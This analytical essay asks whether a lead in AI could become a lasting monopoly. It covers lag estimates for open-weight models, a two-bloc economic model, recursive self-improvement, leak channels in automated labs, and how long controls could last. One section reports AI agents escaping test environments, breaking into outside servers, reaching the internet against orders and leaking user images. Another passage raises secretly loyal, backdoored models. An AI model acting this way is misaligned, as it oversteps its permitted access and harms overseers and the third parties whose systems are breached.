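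A leader can also shorten its own lead by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. The company said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed competitors the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. The bombing of Hiroshima had similarly shown Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb could work, but they still needed years to produce plutonium.

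The speed of experiments also affects how long a lead lasts. A new turbine blade may need years of testing, while a small AI experiment can finish in hours or days. A follower in AI can therefore make many more mistakes in a year and still catch up.

Demand also affects how long a lead lasts. Few countries need a stealth bomber, but many governments and companies want advanced AI and can pay people to imitate it. On all these points, AI models resemble the products with short leads. The chips they run on are more like jet engines, and the machines that make the chips are even more so.

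### How far behind the leaders other AI developers are

Most estimates for AI measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary ones, which keep improving. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on a combined index of tests. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

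After an open-weight model is released, the lag grows by one day every day until a better one appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. If a developer released a new model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, its average lag would be 109 days.

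Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, also estimates the lag in cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

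| Source | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
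| AISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences come from the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI included two tests whose questions were not public, which may be one reason its estimate is the longest in the table.

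Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older proprietary model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If it required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

How far a model trails the leaders can also depend on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second result because it ran fewer tests of that kind. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks but six months behind overall. Barry's longer estimate for cyber ability is for a newer model and a later date, so the proprietary models may have widened their lead in the meantime.

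Predictions that the lag will soon disappear also need care. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. But Dborin also averaged the lag across 18 tests and found that it had barely changed, at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's estimate of the lag was 93 days.

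*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that imitation is getting faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading company introduced an important advance. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first proprietary model. This is compatible with Dborin's flat average, because the paper measures the time to match the first model of an era, and by then the leader has usually released a better one.

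### Unreleased models and closer rivals

All these estimates compare models the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public lag can understate the real lead. For example, if the leader keeps each model private for five months and the follower for one, a public lag of three months would mean a real lead of seven.

A measured lag also covers only the capabilities that followers have already matched. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February does not show how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview.

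However, comparing a company's models with open-weight models exaggerates its lead over its closest competitor. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading companies change places in the rankings from month to month. A company seeking a monopoly would also have to get ahead of these competitors, which have unreleased models of their own.

Leading AI companies have not tried very hard to prevent imitation. They sell access to their models, which allows distillation, and their researchers can move to competitors. A leader that stopped both would probably increase its lead.

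### How a lag becomes a gap

A lag is a length of time, while a gap is a difference in ability. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's ability divided by the follower's is

gap = 2^(lag / doubling time).

One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months for software tasks. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months for cyber tasks, with open-weight models also 5.7 months behind the best proprietary ones. That lag equals one doubling, so the best proprietary models can complete cyber tasks twice as long as open-weight models can.

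| Ability doubles every | Gap at 93 days | Gap at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 8.3 times | 128 times |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows why a constant lag can be misleading. If progress sped up from one doubling a year to one a month, a follower could stay 93 days behind while the gap grew from 1.2 times to more than 8 times. To keep the gap at 1.2 times, the follower would have to cut its lag to about eight days.

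Even at a steady rate of improvement, the absolute gap between leader and follower grows. Suppose the length of task each can complete doubles every four months. When the leader can complete a 12-hour task, a follower 93 days behind can complete one of about seven hours, a gap of five hours. A year later the leader can manage 96 hours and the follower about 56, a gap of 40 hours, although the lag and the ratio are unchanged.

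The follower may also improve faster than the leader. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag proprietary ones by 4.4 months, which means the leading models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. It estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for proprietary models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's predicted date turned out to be wrong, which is a reason not to rely on such a projection.

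How much a gap matters depends on what a challenger needs to do. In a direct contest, such as one between an attacker's AI and a defender's, being several times better could be decisive. But some tasks require only a certain level of ability. In October 2026, although a better proprietary model existed, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

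Arbel and Tokson argue that a military lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rivals, or to threaten them into permanent submission. A leader only a few months ahead would have to do this very quickly or find a way to widen its lead.

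## When a lead in AI could grow by itself

If being ahead made a leader in AI improve faster than its followers, it could widen its lead without attacking them or keeping technology from them. That would satisfy the third premise of the argument for a permanent monopoly, which concerns renewing the lead.

Past leads mostly shrank because copying was cheaper than inventing. AI might be different for two main reasons. The first is that AI could speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement or, in its extreme form, an intelligence explosion. A company with better AI uses it to write code, run experiments and find better training methods, so it gets its next model sooner, and that model does the same work even faster. A competitor with weaker AI goes through the same steps more slowly.

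The other reason is money. A country that uses AI widely earns more and can spend part of the income on chips and data centres. The extra hardware lets it run more AI, which brings in more income and gives developers more experience to learn from. The lead could grow this way even if followers copied every model, because they could not afford to run as many copies.

### A model of two competing blocs

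Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, turns both ideas into equations for a leading bloc and a following one. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware. The equation for the technology gap is:

yearly change in technology gap = *φ* + *λx* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
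|---|---|---|
| *φ* | The leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| *λx* × technology gap | The effect of the gap on itself: negative if imitation closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | *λx* from −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *β* × deployment gap | What the leader learns from using AI more widely | *β* from 0 to 1 |

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader's AI is twice as good. If *λx* is −0.14 and nothing else changes the gap, it halves in about five years. The deployment gap in this equation includes only AI that is running, so a shortage of hardware limits how much the leader can learn.

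The other two gaps have similar equations. Better technology widens the deployment gap at a rate *ρ*, while the follower's adoption of AI narrows it at a rate *λz*. The hardware gap grows at a rate *μ* as the leader reinvests its extra income, and shrinks at a rate *λh* as the follower builds its own hardware.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if *λx* + *λz* is negative and *λx* × *λz* is greater than *β* × *ρ*. Suppose *λx* and *λz* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though imitation works against the leader. If *λx* is positive, the gaps always widen, because *λz* is always negative in the simulations.

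When hardware is scarce, reinvestment matters more, and the gaps can widen if *β* × *μ* exceeds *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*). With *λx* at −0.15, *λh* at −0.25 and *μ* at 0.05, *β* must be above 0.6. A *μ* of 0.05 roughly means spending an extra 5 per cent of national income on AI hardware every year.

### How often the gap became enormous

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start and two kinds of economy, one where investment responds quickly to higher productivity and one where it responds slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap.

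| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap reached a hundredfold in 2,024 runs, or 51 per cent. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of runs. In the rest it widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

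Self-accelerating AI research was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme cases. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from deployment alone drove the remaining two. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-accelerating research and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

The 51 per cent depends on the range of *λx* values Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that a real leader would pull away. Five-eighths of that range is positive and Sytsma drew from it evenly, so about 2,500 runs started from the assumption that AI research accelerates itself. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. If only a tenth of the draws had been positive, the overall figure would have been about 13 per cent.

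The top of the range for *λx* is also a guess. Sytsma starts with software progress equivalent to doubling compute every six months and assumes automated research would make it four times as fast. Half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after imitation, which gives a value of about 0.5. This calculation describes a constant extra speed, but the equation multiplies this value by the size of the gap, so the leader's extra speed keeps rising as it pulls ahead.

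Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that it does what its owners want, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. A version in which AI replaces workers only partly can still produce a lasting advantage. But if imitation became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large without growing forever. The model has no third countries, alliances or wars, and Sytsma says that even a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent.

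### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma reran the extreme cases with the follower acting once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

| Follower's policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-accelerating research | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
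|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | Under 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most when AI research accelerated itself. In that case, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough, twice as often as when it began once the gap was fivefold. The timing of strong denial mattered less without self-acceleration. These results come from only about 80 runs.

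A follower can restrict the leader's supplies only if it controls something the leader needs, as China controls most rare-earth processing. The follower would also have to recognise the danger early, when the leader might have only twice its income and the leader's growth could look much like an ordinary economic boom.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, argued in 2025 that a country could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without conquest. Its economy would outgrow the rest of the world's, and it would eventually produce more than all other countries combined.

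A head start alone does not make a lead keep growing if growth is steady. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and starts doubling its output every year because of AI, and the rest of the world starts doing the same six months later. The leader's share rises to 32 per cent and stays there.

The result changes if growth keeps accelerating because AI and robots design and build better AI and robots. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, then three, then 1.5. The rest of the world again follows the same path six months later. The leader's share rises to 32 per cent after a year, 40 per cent after 18 months and 61 per cent after 22.5 months.

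This acceleration would have to end eventually, and if the leader's growth levelled off, the others would reach the same level six months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those months to gain something that others could not copy, such as control of territory or resources in space.

Trade would also spread the gains. Advanced AI is worth more when it has workers and factories to direct, and most of these are abroad, so the leader's companies could earn more by selling to other countries than by staying at home. Foreign governments could tax the resulting production, and foreign engineers could study the products. Davidson therefore thinks keeping the technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a bloc of allies or a small group that had seized power. The counterargument is that a follower with weaker AI would copy products so slowly that each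 would be obsolete by the time the copy worked.

Foreign suppliers would also have some bargaining power. If the leader needed ASML's lithography machines, ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the country in second place. A leader with very advanced AI might manage without one company, but an embargo on raw materials would be harder to overcome, especially for a small country.

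Sytsma uses estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Unless AI greatly shortened those times, a six-month lead in software could disappear before the leader could turn it into an industrial lead.

Rivals could also attack. If they believed they were about to fall behind for good, they would have a reason to strike early, and chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide or move. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income could still have nuclear weapons. The leader would need to deter such attacks the whole time it was pulling ahead, so a peaceful route to dominance still depends on military strength.

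### Signs of faster AI research in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research division was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

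OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, in November, estimated that agents finished 23 per cent of tasks unaided in March and 46 per cent in October, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

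Google DeepMind published a more cautious assessment in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on its internal index of ability, and the company attributed this to more compute and investment.

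The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) added that agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

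Both statements may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a lot to research yet only keep progress at its old speed. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, since it can cover any case in which AI helps engineers build its successor.

Independent tests have also had mixed results. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, but it measured the ability to find new ideas, which matters more for self-improvement than the ability to check on training runs.

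Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. The rise shows no sign of accelerating within that period. But a point on the index has no fixed practical value, so abilities could still be multiplying every year while the score rises at a constant rate.

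Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long in estimates based on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, as in OpenAI's figures. Naam also reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were accelerating AI progress, though Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report.

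### What the figures cannot settle

Even when agents finish more tasks, a company may not develop better models much sooner. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would remain a bottleneck. Compute is also a bottleneck. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project will go only twice as fast. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments, but it also has much more compute than before.

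The figures are also about speed inside single companies, whereas *λx* concerns the difference between leaders and followers. If every developer gets equally useful agents, they may all speed up together. A follower would then stay the same number of months behind, but each month would represent a larger difference in ability. Even if a leader's research accelerated itself, good imitators could keep *λx* negative.

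A better test would be whether the company with the best internal models improves faster than competitors with similar amounts of compute, and whether its lead in months then grows. Among public models, open-weight models trail the leading ones by a few months, and this gap has not shown that kind of growth so far. But it leaves out unreleased models, the ones companies would use to speed up their own research.

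## Whether AI-run research would stop knowledge from leaking

A fast-growing lead would not last if competitors kept learning how the leader achieved it. The argument for a permanent monopoly therefore has a fourth premise, that the knowledge does not escape. Past leaks are evidence against this premise. Samuel Slater carried spinning technology out of Britain in his memory, Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the atomic bomb, and Gernot Zippe rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge in Virginia. Each man had learned the technology by working on it, and far fewer people would have that chance if AI systems did the work.

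### Ten people and a million AI researchers

One laboratory trying to build better AI might employ 3,000 people. Another might have ten human staff, who set its goals and check its results, and a million copies of an AI model that do everything else.

Suppose each human employee has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving away something important in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak is 95 per cent in the large laboratory and 1 per cent in the small one.

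AI researchers cannot emigrate or take a job with a competitor, and they have no careers to advance by publishing. Their owner has more control over them than the Soviet Union had over the scientists in its closed cities. The owner can read every message they write, show each copy only the part of a problem it needs, and delete the copy afterwards.

Leaked information would also go out of date sooner. If the automated laboratory did research 100 times as fast as people can, a document that took a spy one month to deliver would be as outdated when it arrived as a document more than eight years old is today. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* makes a similar argument about "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. During the industrial revolution, spies had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. An AI company could keep its ideas in-house,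 and competitors might have only a few years or months to get them.

### How many people AI research still needs

Every leading AI laboratory has far more than ten employees. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 about controlling the pace of automated AI research, and many others did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are also still advertising jobs, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* archives the listings daily.

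IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even that might not reduce the staff to ten. If AI took over 99 per cent of the work in a laboratory of 3,000 people, 30 people could do the rest at the old pace. For the laboratory to work ten times as fast, it would need about 300 people to do those remaining tasks. A holder might therefore have to choose between faster research and fewer insiders.

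*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI-run research that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Some participants expected each advance in automation to speed up the next until people had almost no part in research. Others thought that people would keep doing the tasks that were hard for AI, or that progress would keep creating new kinds of work for them. One participant from a frontier company had used AI to make about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The participants disagreed about whether such gains would continue, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance.

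### Departing staff

AI systems that do research cannot leave a laboratory, but many of the people they replace would. If a laboratory cut its staff from 3,000 to ten, 2,990 people would take their knowledge elsewhere. Some would know how the laboratory had automated its research, which is probably what competitors would most want to learn.

The laboratory could pay former employees not to join competitors for a time, as Google DeepMind has done in Britain. If research had become 100 times as fast, a year's delay would make most of their technical knowledge obsolete. But a competitor could still use that older knowledge to start automating its own work.

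Each of the ten remaining employees would be more valuable to a spy, because a few managers of an automated laboratory might have access to a whole project, while most people in a large laboratory know only part of one. Foreign intelligence services could also concentrate on bribing or threatening those ten. If that raised each person's yearly chance of leaking to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40 per cent.

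### Publication

Leading laboratories became more secretive before AI did much of their research. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study which found that the industry was withholding key information. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, reports that an index of AI companies' openness fell from 58 to 40 in one year, and that Stanford found developers had released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code. According to HAI's *Research and Development*, frontier laboratories have stopped reporting how many weights their models have.

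AI companies still publish some of their research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended. Because the study covers only these topics, it does not show how much the companies still publish about making models more capable.

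Greater secrecy has not yet helped the leading AI laboratories pull ahead of their competitors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that laboratories are disclosing less, yet the leading models are nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models are more competitive than ever. Competitors may be learning through other channels or making the same discoveries themselves.

A laboratory run by AI could stop publishing more easily because it would not have to attract human researchers who wanted credit for their work. It might still release some results to impress investors or customers, and it could not stop its competitors from publishing. Stanford HAI reports that China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, and a company in any country can read those papers.

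### Conversations and spies

AI systems that do research have no friends at other companies, so they would not give away secrets in conversation with them. Human researchers often need outside contacts for their work, and companies already try to control what those researchers share. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Another had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its corporate interests, which the company denies. OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so the case doesn't show whether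 anything useful reached a competitor.

The managers of an automated laboratory would still talk to one another, so knowledge could leak through their conversations. Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, report that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer after the company found a recorder hidden in a conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says staff found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. Executives and others often used the room to discuss confidential research and business plans. Prosecutors allege that the engineer planted the device and had no permission to attend meetings there. They still have to prove these allegations.

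If AI did the engineers' work, fewer people could get near such a room. But executives are probably among the last people a company would replace, and if they alone knew its plans, their conversations would reveal more.

### A workforce that someone could steal

A foreign government that recruits a human researcher gets only what that person knows. If it stole the weights of an AI researcher, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed. A government with a hundredth of the chips needed to run a million copies could run 10,000, twice MIRI's 2025 estimate of the total research staff at leading AI companies.

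A lack of tacit knowledge slowed the Soviet engineers who had blueprints of the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The thief would also avoid much of this problem, because a stolen AI researcher would already have the skills it learned in training. The AI researchers would also probably communicate in writing, so their files could preserve many details that human colleagues would keep in their heads.

Arbel and Tokson consider private AI companies easier targets than classified nuclear sites, because the companies keep their models in data centres connected to networks. They mention at least one known case in which someone broke into a major AI company's systems and stole proprietary data, and they think other breaches may have gone unnoticed.

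An automated laboratory could be easier to defend in some ways. Because few employees would need access, it could disconnect more of its computers from outside networks, and it could assign thousands of AI systems to look for intruders. Its attackers would also have AI. A leader with much better AI might fix its software flaws before anyone else could find them, but a leader only a few months ahead would face attackers almost as capable as its defenders. It would also have to protect every route to the weights, because a thief needs only one.

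### AI systems that act against orders

The AIs doing the research could themselves cause a leak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on 20 July that an internal model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's usual tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model. That month it also revealed that a group of its agents had got out of a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find information for a task. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system during testing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

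OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face incident were not enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, and the company paused training again. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, this time in environments without internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

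None of these accounts describes an AI system giving research secrets to a competitor. But a model that can reach the internet against orders may be able to send information out. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Even very rare failures would add up in a large AI workforce. If a million AI researchers each took 1,000 actions a day, a fault that affected one action in a billion would appear about once a day. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a situation that led one to break the rules could lead many others to do the same. An insider might exploit this by training the original model to be secretly loyal to someone outside the laboratory.

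Cutting models off from the internet reduces these risks but does not remove them, since people must still bring data in and take results out. It may also slow research that depends on outside information, which would give competitors time to catch up.

### Products and automated imitation

Customers can learn from a product even if its maker explains nothing. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek may have trained V3 on the answers of OpenAI's models, or the public web pages in V3's training data may have contained copies of those answers. Companies also study the methods behind competitors' models. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had made it.

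AI could do much of this work in future. How much it would help a follower depends on how fast the follower's AI is compared with the leader's. Mansfield found that imitating a product took about 70 per cent as long as developing it. If an innovation would take human researchers five years and the leader's AI works 100 times as fast, the leader would finish in 18 days.

| Follower's research speed | Time to copy the innovation | What the leader does meanwhile, in years of research at the human pace |
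|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 3.5 years | 350 |
| 10 times as fast | 4 months | 35 |
| 50 times as fast | 26 days | 7 |
| 100 times as fast | 13 days | 3.5 |

To keep up by copying, this follower would need AI at least 70 times as fast as human researchers. At that speed it could copy each innovation in the 18 days the leader took to produce the next one. A follower that relied on people would fall further and further behind, even if it could steal every document it needed.

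The 70 per cent figure is an average for work by human engineers. Imitating an AI method may be much quicker if the follower only needs to learn one idea. A physical product that requires a new factory could take longer, however clever the follower's AI is.

The leader could prevent copying by selling nothing, but *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project that keeps its innovations to itself might lose income and fall behind one that sells them. As a compromise, the leader could sell medicines or machines designed by its AI and keep the AI private. Those products would reveal much less about how to build AI.

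### Independent invention and secret progress

A follower can also make a discovery without any information from the leader, and its own AI would help. Knowing that an approach works makes the search easier, as it did for DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1.

An automated laboratory could try to avoid giving competitors such hints. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with little visible effect until a company used the resulting systems outside its own walls. A company whose internal models gave it an important research advantage might keep its best one private for longer. Open-weight models could then fall much further behind the best private models without outsiders noticing.

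Outsiders would have few reliable ways to detect that a company had automated its research. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how companies divide their spending between people and computers, how much work they delegate to AI, and whether they stop hiring junior engineers. But companies release such information voluntarily and selectively. Job figures could also come too late, because AI might take over employees' work before hiring changed. Toner and colleagues found that recent transparency rules in California and the European Union require little disclosure of this kind. Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who revealed dangerous but lawful research might have no protection. A whistleblower from a staff of ten would also be easy to identify.

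Secrecy of this kind would hide the leader's methods better than its general direction. OpenAI has publicly announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so competitors can learn that goal without spying. Stanford HAI also notes that outsiders can estimate how much compute a company uses for training even when it discloses nothing. A sudden increase could persuade a rival government to spend more on its own program, even though it might not reveal a new method.

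### Which channels would close

| Leak channel | With 3,000 human researchers | With ten people and a million AI researchers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | Competitors can hire them every year | Many leave during automation, then almost nobody | Nearly closes after an initial surge |
| Publication | Researchers want credit for their work | Managers decide what to release, but competitors still publish | The holder can close its own part |
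| Conversation | Thousands of people have outside contacts | Only the managers and their advisers do | Narrows |
| Spies | Many possible recruits, most with partial knowledge | Few recruits, but one theft could copy the whole workforce | Fewer opportunities, greater damage |
| AI acting against orders | A small risk while AI has limited access | A million systems handle all the secrets | Widens |
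| Products sold | Customers and competitors study them | The same, with AI to help | Stays open unless the holder stops selling |
| Independent invention | Competitors need skilled researchers | Competitors need capable AI and chips | Stays open and probably widens |

Automation would most restrict what companies learn by hiring a rival's researchers or talking to them. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, research executives rated both methods as less useful than independent research or taking products apart. Hiring may matter more in AI than it did in the industries surveyed, as the signing bonuses of 2025 suggest, so automation could still slow competitors considerably.

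Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends mainly on how many chips the followers have and how fast their AI is. With plenty of chips and AI almost as fast as the leader's, they could rediscover most methods even if the leader's ten employees never spoke to anyone. If they had too few chips, they couldn't test many ideas or run many copies of a stolen model, so an occasional leak would do the leader little harm.

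## Whether a monopoly could be kept up indefinitely

A leader that could survive occasional leaks would still need controls that kept working after their designers had died and conditions had changed. The argument's fifth premise is that controls can last this long, which history cannot confirm. Even the nuclear oligopoly, one of the most durable modern examples, is less than a century old.

### Lasting long and lasting forever

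A monopoly can recover from many small failures, but it ends if a challenger gets the technology and the holder cannot take it away again. If the chance of this is *p* every year, the monopoly lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk can be no higher than about 0.07 per cent. For a million years, the limit is about one in 1.4 million.

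The outcome depends heavily on how the risk changes over time, as these cases with invented numbers show.

| Risk of an irreversible break | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.004% | Practically no chance |
| 0.07% a year, constant | 93% | 50% | Practically no chance |
| 0.07% a year, doubling every century | 93% | Practically no chance | Practically no chance |
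| 1% a year, halving every century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% a year, halving every ten years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 5% per term of office, each term twice as long as the last, starting at ten years | 84% | 71% | 43% |

If the yearly risk of a monopoly ending keeps halving, the monopoly has a real chance of lasting forever, and most of the danger comes early. If the risk halves every century, a monopoly that survives its first 300 years has a 78 per cent chance of surviving forever. MacAskill's example, in which each term of office is twice as long as the last, gives a different result if every term carries the same risk. A million years spans only about 17 terms, but the chance of survival still falls slowly towards zero.

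Risks from different causes add up, and the risk that declines most slowly limits how long a monopoly can last. If its holder removed every risk except one, which had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the monopoly each year, the monopoly would have a 50% chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

The risk of losing the monopoly might fall over time as the holder found and fixed weak points, experts outside its control retired, and hidden chips wore out. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) adds that new technologies would stop disrupting the existing order once people had invented nearly everything possible. Until then, however, the risk might rise, because training a given model takes less and less compute, so more people can afford to do it. A monopoly might therefore have to survive a dangerous period in which technology was improving and getting cheaper before it became safer.

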